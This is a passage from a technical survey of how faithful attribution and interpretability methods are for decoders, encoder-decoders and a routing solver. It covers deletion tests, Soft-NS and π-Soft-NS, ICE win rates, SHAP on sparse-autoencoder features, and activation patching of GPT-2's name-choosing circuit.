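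| Words changed | Fall for "noir" | Fall for the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" (prompt) | 0 | 4.5 |
| "black" (prompt) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| "Le chien" (generated) | 2.8 | not scored |

"Black" is the most important word for "noir", and "dog" is the most important for the sentence. Both are correct model-agnostic claims about the same model.

Nguyen proposes that reports of such scores should state five choices: the quantity explained, what stays fixed, the output, how the model generates it, and which words or other features can receive credit. Leaving out the last choice can lead to what Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and most of the credit for the invented word goes to the summary's preceding words. The scores show only that those words helped predict the next one, but a developer might take them to mean that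 the document had nothing to do with the error. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer has to hold the summary fixed and score only the document. When Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a decoder's answers to 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit and the question 25%.

The same choices apply to a deletion test. If the scores explain "Le chien est noir", the tester should change the prompt and recalculate the probability of that sentence. If the model instead wrote a new sentence, such as "Le chien dort", the test would no longer check the scores for the original one.

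### Influence that passes through generated words

Holding the earlier output fixed can hide part of a prompt word's influence. "Dog" scores 0 for "noir" in the table, but the model wrote "chien" because of "dog", and the adjective is masculine because of "chien". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, found that many methods for scoring a prompt add up only its direct effects on each generated token and discard indirect effects like this one.

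Their method, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to score every earlier token for each generated token. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence along all routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where A² covers routes through one intermediate token, A³ through two, and so on. In the example, rescaling 3.7 and 2.8 gives "black" 57% of the influence on "noir" and "Le chien" 43%. If "Le chien" depends only on "dog", CAGE passes the 43% on to "dog".

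Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that require several steps. It improved the scores of existing methods by 40% on average and by up to 134%. However, CAGE discards negative scores, so it leaves out words that made an output less likely, and it assumes that influence combines by simple multiplication and addition. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. A route through "chien" is visible in the text, and anyone who can run the model can test it by replacing the word, so this claim is also model-agnostic, even though it describes intermediate steps.

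### Hiding a word from a decoder

Masked fine-tuning suits encoders because they already have a mask symbol, which most decoders lack. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested substitutes on GPT-2. They kept the words that attention ranked highest in film reviews and either deleted the rest or replaced them with an "unknown" or padding token. The kept words preserved the prediction better than random words in 59.8% of comparisons with deletion, but in about 13% with replacement, where they describe the model's outputs as degenerate.

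*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats a prompt token as unknown instead of replacing it with a substitute symbol. The token's position remains, but any token in the vocabulary could fill it. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability when that token is unknown.

Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, changing a word in the prompt can affect only the vectors at that word and after it. In the translation prompt, hiding "dog" can change the vectors at "is" and "black" but not those at "Translate to French". A score based on a vector in a later layer may therefore credit a word for information that came from an earlier one, such as crediting "black" for information from "dog".

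*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models because a model can ignore a passage and answer from what it learned in training. It also warns that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer. If hiding the supposedly important words does not change the answer, that is evidence against the explanation. But if no word in the passage affects the answer, the test cannot show which of two rankings of the words is better.

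### Tests that keep different amounts of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined two tests that Zhao and Shan had proposed in 2024 as gentler alternatives to deletion. The tester treats each word's attribution score sᵢ, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word's input vector. Otherwise the vector becomes all zeros. The tester then compares the model's probabilities for the next token, p, with the new probabilities, p′, using the Hellinger distance:

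$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If D₀ is the distance after zeroing every vector, the measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency that keeps each word i with probability sᵢ, and Soft-NC is a version of comprehensiveness that removes each word with that probability. Higher values are better for both. For example, if D₀ is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2 after keeping the important words and 0.4 after removing them, Soft-NS is 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.5.

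Both measures favour methods that give high scores to many words. The expected number of words kept in Soft-NS is the sum of the scores, so a method can improve its result just by raising them all. Huang and Chan found large differences on film reviews with Llama:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
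| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method, because they kept the most text.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here m is the number of words. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.7 words on average and the second keeps 1.11. When π is 0.425, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, and the two sets of word scores become the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each, and report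 the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

The correction equalises the amount of text but does not make that text resemble the model's training data, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. A vector of zeros may not correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so two decoders that respond identically to every text could respond differently in this test. Strictly, the measures test how a particular network responds to changes in its input vectors, although researchers use them to compare claims about words.

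### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan also proposed an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, that combines attention with gradients at each generated token. In a chosen layer, let **o** be the attention output at the position that predicts the next token, ℓ the score (logit) of that token before the softmax, and **v**ᵢ the value vector at word i. The word's score is

$$g_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_c}$$

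The gradient w_c measures how much the c-th entry of the attention output affects the token's score. For λᵢ, Huang and Chan rescale the similarities between queries and keys to run from 0 to 1, instead of using the usual attention weight, because softmax often puts nearly all the weight on a few words. They then add the scores from several layers.

This replacement can describe the network's steps poorly. In the earlier example "film was dull", the ordinary attention weights and a gradient of (−1, 0) correctly give "dull" all the credit, with a score of 0.36 against 0 for the other words. The similarities were 1, 2 and 0, which rescale to 0.5, 1 and 0, so Grad-ELLM would give "dull" a score of 0, like the other words. In a long text, only the word with the lowest similarity always loses all its credit, but the other scores also differ from the contributions the attention head made.

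Huang and Chan compared the methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They used five datasets: two of film reviews (IMDb and SST2), one of yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), one of questions about stories (TellMeWhy) and one of biographies to continue (WikiBio). For TellMeWhy and WikiBio, they tested every fifth generated token. The table gives averages over all five datasets.

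| Method | Llama π-Soft-NS | Llama π-Soft-NC | Mistral π-Soft-NS | Mistral π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Raw attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
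| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest π-Soft-NC for both models, but its lead on Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, where it scored 2.398 and even random scores reached 1.888. No method is clearly best on π-Soft-NS. Values above 1 mean that removing some words changed the prediction more than removing all of them, which suggests that the damaged text itself disrupted the model's predictions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average π-Soft-NC on Llama is 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), raw attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing, for each dataset and model, the number of layers that worked best on these measures.

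Most methods did better than random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because models need more context to do the tasks at all or because the methods rank the top words badly. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Grad-ELLM again had the highest π-Soft-NC, narrowly ahead of raw attention (0.420 against 0.416). Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage is speed, as it took 0.32 seconds per review on the smaller Llama, compared with 6.45 for Integrated Gradients and 45.2 for value zeroing.

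In these tests, the model recalculated its attention weights after each change to the input. Huang and Chan also ran the tests with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text, so a change could affect the output only through the value vectors and later steps. With fixed weights, Grad-ELLM's π-Soft-NC score on Llama fell to 0.500, below value zeroing's 0.532.

### Comparisons with random words

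Basu and Chakraborty built their framework, ICE, around a comparison with chance. The tester keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

where s is the model's score for its original answer. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the probability is 0.72, and with no input it is 0.50, so the two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. The tester then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation's words beat 46 of them, the *win rate* is 92%.

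ICE can remove the other words in two ways. It can delete them, which leaves a short, broken text, or it can use *retrieval infill*, which replaces them with passages from other examples in the dataset after filtering out words that directly indicate a label. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English datasets.

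The choice between deletion and infill sometimes reversed the result. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, attention scores for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen 2.5, the rates were almost the same, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Deletion usually gave higher rates on short texts, but infill gave higher rates for most models on long film reviews. For Llama 3.2, the rate on these reviews was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill.

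Comparing with random words controls for how much text the tester removes, but these gaps show that it does not control for every effect of the intervention. For example, infilled text may contain evidence for a different answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the explanation.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. In several reviews, Llama 3.1's gradient ranked the opening "a" above words such as "gorgeous", and every random set did better. But many of the 18 rates were close to 50% and only two were below 40%, so the count overstates the evidence that the explanations were misleading. Win rates also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts.

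The e-SNLI dataset includes words that people highlighted as reasons for each answer. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much these overlapped with the words that each method selected for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. The six correlations between this overlap and the win rate were all between −0.018 and 0.033. On this dataset, explanations that matched people's highlights were no more likely to pass the faithfulness test, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to use human ratings as evidence of faithfulness.

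ICE changes only the text the model reads, so Basu and Chakraborty call what they measure behavioural faithfulness and do not treat it as evidence about internal mechanisms.

### Scores for features inside a decoder

Attribution methods can also score a network's internal values. A single activation is often hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents an activation vector with a few active "features" from a large dictionary, then combines them to reconstruct the vector. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately while using few features, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something people can recognise.

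Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained two separate classifiers, called probes, that used the features active at a film review's last token to predict whether the review was positive. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient to score the features' contributions to each probe's prediction. The three methods must agree on the first probe, which was a linear model. The second was a small neural network with 116 selected features as inputs, and the methods' rankings for it had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80.

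To measure causal effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one feature at a time, reconstructed the activation vector and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. They recorded how each change affected the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. As a baseline, they reconstructed the vector without changing any feature, so that the autoencoder's errors would not count as effects.

| Method (neural network probe) | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
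|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Input × gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The methods agreed with one another far better than they agreed with the interventions, and none of the correlations with direction was distinguishable from zero. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they identify what GPT-2 uses, since they share assumptions and can produce the same errors.

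Part of the mismatch may come from the probe. SHAP explained the probe's prediction, but the interventions measured GPT-2's preference between two words. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose "wonderful", so SHAP's scores could be accurate for the probe and still fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the comparison deliberately because people usually want such scores to explain the language model, and their result counts against using the scores that way.

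They also tested sentences where they knew the cause of a change. After they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above another feature chosen at random 79% of the time. After they deleted a review's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, about the same as chance, even though GPT-2's preference had moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may spread small changes over many features. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, but it tests model-based claims directly by changing a feature and observing GPT-2's response.

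### Training a model for the interventions

*Agreement* and *validity*, the two conditions that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets for a faithful attribution, help to separate these problems. For agreement, if Δℓ is the observed change in an output token's logit and Δℓ̂ is the change that the scores predict, then

$$|\Delta\ell - \Delta\hat{\ell}| \le \xi$$

must hold for every intervention in a stated family, where ξ is a tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have covered those interventions. Hiding words from GPT-2 with a padding token fails validity, whatever the scores predict. SHAP's scores for GPT-2's features fail agreement, at least when people use them to predict GPT-2's preference.

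The company Guide Labs trained a model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. It generates text in blocks by filling in masked tokens, and each token can draw on its own block and earlier blocks but not later ones. During training, each block had its own random masking rate, from almost none of its tokens to almost all. Steerling therefore learned to treat the mask symbol as missing information, and most decoders have no such symbol. If masking a passage leaves the model's answer unchanged, this is good evidence that the model did not need the passage, because the result is much less likely to come from a strange input.

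Training a model on masks does not guarantee that a method's scores will match the effects of masking. Suppose a prompt mentions twice that the dog is black. Masking either mention may leave "noir" just as likely, while masking both makes it much less likely. In that case, a method that divides the credit equally wrongly predicts that masking one mention will make "noir" less likely. This is the same problem as max(a, b) at (1, 1), and it can arise even when masks are common in training. Guide Labs scores Steerling's prompt words with Integrated Gradients, starting from the mask symbol's vector. Both ends of that path occurred in training, but the points between them are blends of a mask and a word, which did not. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern a different part of the model, so they do not test these scores.

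That part is a *concept module* just before the output. It divides the logit of each output token y into contributions φ from individual concepts, plus a remainder ρ:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

If a concept contributes 1.2 to a token's logit, removing that contribution at this step lowers the logit by exactly 1.2. This claim is model-based and in perfect agreement with the network, which computes the logit by adding these contributions. It covers only the last step, and the layers that compute how active each concept is are as hard to interpret as those of any transformer. Some concepts also have no human label, and a labelled one may carry extra information. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender, so its contribution would be correct but its label incomplete. Guide Labs says the guarantee applies to specified questions and does not claim that people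 can understand the whole model.

Steerling's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so a model with these constraints can still be useful for ordinary work. But applying the constraints to an existing decoder would change the model, as masked fine-tuning does.

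## Translation and routing models with both an encoder and a decoder

In an encoder-decoder model, each output token depends on the encoder's vectors and on the output tokens before it. An explanation has to account for both and make clear whether "the source" means the input words or the encoder's vectors.

### Two routes to each output token

The decoder reads the encoder's vectors through cross-attention. This works like the attention inside an encoder, except that the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder. If H holds the encoder's final vectors and B the decoder's current ones, the weights are

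$$\text{CA} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(BW_Q)(HW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the number of entries in a key vector. Each row belongs to one output token and divides a total weight of 1 among the source positions. In other attention layers, the decoder draws on the output tokens before the current one, called the prefix.

Suppose a model translates the German sentence "Er steht früh auf" as "He gets up early". "Steht" alone means "stands", but together with "auf" it means "gets up". In this invented example, the model gives "up" a probability of 0.95 after writing "He gets". Hiding "auf" while keeping "He gets" lowers this to 0.60. Replacing "gets" with "rises" while keeping the German sentence lowers it to 0.02. A heatmap over the German words cannot show the second effect. If its scores always sum to 1, they attribute "up" entirely to the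 German words, although changing "gets" had the larger effect.

To choose "gets", the decoder needs information about "auf", but it doesn't have to attend to that position, because the encoder's own attention can copy the information into the vector at "steht". Cross-attention might put 0.80 of its weight on "steht" and 0.02 on "auf". Deleting "auf" from the source would then change the translation to "He stands early", which supports a model-agnostic claim about the word. But setting the encoder's final vector at "auf" to zero might change nothing, which supports a model-based claim about the vector.

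Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, ran two kinds of experiment on models that transcribe or translate speech. They blanked out random parts of a recording 20,000 times, separately set random encoder vectors to zero 20,000 times, and recorded how the probability of each output token changed. They compared these changes with cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers. When their largest model translated English speech into Italian text, cross-attention had a correlation of 0.55 with the effects of changing the recording and 0.68 with the effects of changing the vectors. The difference is consistent with the encoder moving information between positions. But even for the encoder vectors, which cross-attention uses directly, the correlations across models and tasks were only 0.52 to 0.75.

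The "half" in the title comes from treating a correlation of about 0.5 as half of the input's relevance. Squaring a correlation is the usual way to get a share of variation, and squaring the correlations with the recording, which range from 0.49 to 0.63, gives only 24 to 40%.

### Dividing the credit between source and prefix

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each output token owes to the source and how much to the prefix. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted token and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. The total stays the same throughout, so at every step t

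$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The first token of a translation has no prefix, so all of its attribution goes to the source sentence. In an English-to-French model, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. When Voita and colleagues gave the model prefixes from unrelated sentences, the source's share fell at every position, even with a prefix of only one token. This pattern resembles a known failure in which a translation model produces fluent text that has little to do with the source.

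The method makes the two shares sum to 1, so the sum is no evidence that they are right. Layer-wise relevance propagation can also score equivalent networks differently, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out. Its shares would need checking against the network's steps before they could support a model-based claim. Voita and colleagues relied on a judgement of plausibility when they counted only positive contributions, because heatmaps that included negative ones did not look reasonable to them.

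*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) takes a more direct approach by adding small random noise to the input vectors of the source words many times and measuring how much the output token's probability varies. It then does the same to the prefix, leaving the source unchanged. The two results don't have to add up to a fixed total, and they describe only how the model responds to small changes in its inputs.

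### Teaching a student translator with a teacher's explanations

Another way to judge an explanation is by how much it helps a learner. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained student models to imitate a teacher model's answers, with and without the teacher's explanations, and measured how much the explanations improved the students' agreement with the teacher. The students saw explanations only during training, because an explanation available at test time can reveal the answer. For example, if it highlighted the first word whenever the teacher's label was negative and the second whenever it was positive, a student could copy the teacher perfectly without learning anything about how the teacher reaches its answers.

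Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, brought the idea to translation, but their students received the explanations at test time too. The procedure had four steps:

1. A trained translator, the teacher, processes a source sentence together with its human translation. An attribution method scores the connection between every source token and every target token.
2. The highest score in each row of this table becomes 1 and the others become 0.
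3. An untrained student with the same architecture learns to translate. In every encoder layer, the table multiplies the student's attention scores before the softmax.
4. The student translates new sentences, each with its own table.

They measured the results in BLEU, which scores how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, up to a maximum of 100.

| Table given to the student | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
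|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Matching parts of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |

Attention and value zeroing helped much more than the gradient. The tables in the last row were made from word labels, without a translator. A language-processing tool labelled the words in both sentences as nouns, verbs and so on, and each table had a 1 wherever the labels matched. On two of the four language pairs, these tables helped more than any explanation of the teacher.

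*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, a larger follow-up by the group, compared eight methods and kept the full range of scores instead of reducing them to 0 and 1. The teachers were Marian-MT, with 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million. The student had Marian-MT's architecture, so it was smaller only than mBART. To get closer to faithfulness, the group also trained students to reproduce Marian-MT's translations instead of human ones. The table gives the BLEU scores for this version when the maps multiply the student's attention scores, which was usually the best way to combine the two.

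| Map given to the student | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.55 | 53.38 | 59.45 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Input × gradient | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
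| Gradient SHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

When students learned from human translations, attention maps raised the German–English score from 25.8 to 45.8. Random maps lowered it to 23.0, so the gains did not come simply from giving the student a map of any kind.

### What a better student shows

These maps can leak the answer in the way Pruthi and colleagues warned about, because computing a map requires the finished translation. A map for "He gets up early" covers four English words and one for "He rises early" covers three, so the student could work out from its shape alone which version to write. The follow-up article calls this an oracle setting and uses the scores only to compare methods. But some methods may leak more than others, and the ranking would then partly reflect how much each method leaks.

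An accurate attention map can also fail to help a student. mBART's map correctly recorded the model's average attention weights, which are high on the last source token. For German–English, adding this map to the student's scores, averaging the two, or replacing the scores with the map all gave slightly worse results than using no map. The part-of-speech tables were useful even though they contained no information about any teacher.

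A map's effect also depends on where it enters the student. Putting the maps into cross-attention usually made translations worse, even though cross-attention, like the maps, connects source words to target words. The maps helped when put into the encoder's attention, which normally connects source words to one another. The student's use of a map therefore need not resemble what the teacher did.

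The group's own explanation of the ranking supports this. They trained a separate transformer to predict each method's maps from a sentence and its translation. The better it predicted the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token, the more that method's maps helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The group concludes that the most useful maps are those a transformer can reproduce. Whether a transformer can reproduce them depends on the maps and on transformers in general.

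A better student is good evidence that a map contains usable information about how the source and the translation correspond. It is weak evidence for a model-agnostic claim about the teacher, because the test never changes the teacher's input to check whether its output changes as the map predicts. It is even weaker evidence for a model-based claim, which would require intervening in the teacher's layers. The result can also depend on how the learner uses the explanation. In question answering, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) finds that attribution explanations produced gains in tests with a judge but not in students trained on them.

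### Probing a routing solver's encoder

Encoder-decoders also solve problems that involve no text. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. The encoder produces a vector for each location from information such as its position, demand and delivery times. The decoder then uses these vectors and the route so far to choose each next stop, much as a translation model uses the source and the prefix. Afifi combined three encoders with two decoders. One encoder used ordinary attention, and the other two were graph networks, which build in the connections between locations. The "hard-mask" decoder could choose only stops that broke no rule, while the "recourse" decoder could break rules during training but was penalized for doing so.

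To find out what the encoders represent, Afifi used *probing*. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects its vectors h, and trains a simple classifier to predict some property from them, for example

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ turns the result into a probability, and w and b are the only values that training adjusts. If the classifier does well on new examples, the vectors contain information about the property in a form that is easy to read.

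For one property, whether vehicles could finish their routes without returning to the depot, F1 scores were about 1.00 for the graph encoders but only about 0.50 for the attention encoder. Yet the direction in which the attention encoder's vectors varied most had a correlation of −1.00 with this property, so a linear classifier should have been able to detect it. A low score therefore does not prove that the information is missing, because it can result from how the researcher reads the vectors.

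More basically, the decoder may not use the information that a high-scoring probe reads. Suppose an encoder stores a customer's demand in the first entry of a vector and its closing time in the second, and the decoder scores each customer as −2 times the first entry. A probe could read the closing time perfectly, but changing the second entry would never change the route. In a real case, the dementia classifier's output layer did not use an informative vector. Afifi also notes that a decoder may not use a constraint that the encoder represents clearly.

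Afifi went beyond probing by pushing the vectors along particular directions and checking whether the related property changed as predicted. The predictions held every time when counted by property, but only 48 to 59% of the time when counted by direction. Afifi measured changes in the property, not in the next stop. To show that the decoder uses the information, an experimenter would have to change it inside the network and check whether the route changes.

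### Equally faithful explanations with different reasons

Afifi compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as explanations of the decoder's choices. With the attention encoder, gradients assigned about 60% of the credit to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. DeepLIFT assigned more of the credit to the decoder's running state. The explanation for why the solver chose a stop could therefore depend on the method.

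In a deletion test, masking the location that the gradient ranked highest changed about 47 to 52% of decisions, depending on the solver. Averaged over all six solvers, the three methods' rates were within two percentage points of one another, so the test did not distinguish them. Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can support different accounts of a decision.

Part of the reason is that the test removes locations, while the methods disagree about features. To rank locations, Afifi added up the sizes of all the feature scores at each one:

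$$s_i = \sum_f |g_{i,f}|$$

where g is the score for feature f at location i. Suppose one method gives a customer's demand 0.6 and its time window 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Both give the customer a total of 0.7, and masking the customer removes both features at once. The test would rate the methods equally even if only the demand mattered. Their equal scores support the claim that the decision depends on this customer, but not either method's claim about why.

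Changing one feature at a time can settle such a disagreement. Afifi searched this way for a small change, such as a later delivery deadline or a larger vehicle, that would make the solver choose differently or make a forbidden stop possible. The search reran the solver to check each candidate change, and it succeeded at 32 to 49% of steps. A claim such as "With a later deadline, the solver would have chosen the other customer" is model-agnostic, and rerunning the solver tests it directly.

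In these runs, the search sometimes made a forbidden stop possible for recourse solvers (3 to 6% of steps) but never for hard-mask solvers. The hard mask normally excludes forbidden stops from the search. The rate remained zero when Afifi included them in the search for hard-mask solvers too, so the difference came from what the solvers had learned, not just from the mask.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

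An attribution method can produce a convincing heatmap that depends more on the network's design than on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a check for this, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

Afifi adapted the check by comparing how often masking the top location changed the decision in trained and randomised solvers.

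| Encoder | Trained weights | Random weights | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | about 1.7 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | about 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised sub-networks | 47% | 14% | about 3.5 |

The three encoders look almost the same with trained weights but differ with random weights. Afifi therefore concludes that part of what the attributions highlight in the attention-based solver comes from its architecture, not from training.

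The ratio is harder to interpret than the original check. A randomised solver's decisions still depend on some locations, and a good attribution method should find them, so changed decisions in a randomised solver do not necessarily count against the method. Many of the 27% may also have been near-ties. In the randomised attention-based solver, masking the top location lowered the log-probability of the chosen stop by only 0.01 on average, compared with 6.18 after training.

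An explanation that passes the check depends on the trained weights. The check cannot show whether the explanation describes the solver's steps or only its behaviour, because randomising the weights changes both.

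## A circuit in GPT-2 for choosing a name

The best-known model-based claim about a decoder concerns how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues this sentence with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 heads that produces this answer and assigned a function to each group of heads.

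The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

### The proposed steps

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The table lists the heads they think carry it out.

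| Type of head | Number | Position where they act | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and record the same information |
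| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) work by changing the name movers' query vectors, which help determine where those heads attend.

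### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another run to see what it causes. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments used pairs of prompts like this:

- Original: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Source: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The experimenter runs GPT-2 on the source prompt and saves the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. The experimenter then runs GPT-2 on the original prompt, replaces those heads' outputs with the saved ones, and lets the later layers run as usual.

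In both prompts, "John" is the repeated name and "Mary" is the correct answer. If the heads' outputs contained only the repeated name, the swap would change nothing. But if they contain the position of the first "John", the saved outputs will point to the first name in the sentence, which in the original prompt is "Mary". The name movers should then avoid "Mary" and copy "John". Across the dataset, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average GPT-2 now gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

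Wang and colleagues also varied the repeated name in the source prompt. The table gives the average logit difference after each swap.

| Repeated name in the source prompt | First mention in the same position | First mention in the other name's position |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the position is the same and −1 if it is swapped, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The heads' outputs therefore carry information about both the name and its position, and the position matters more. "Discard the repeated name" loosely describes a step that relies mostly on where the name first appeared.

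To find the circuit's heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with *path patching*. This version of patching changes only a head's direct effect on one chosen part of the network, while holding the other heads at their original values.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

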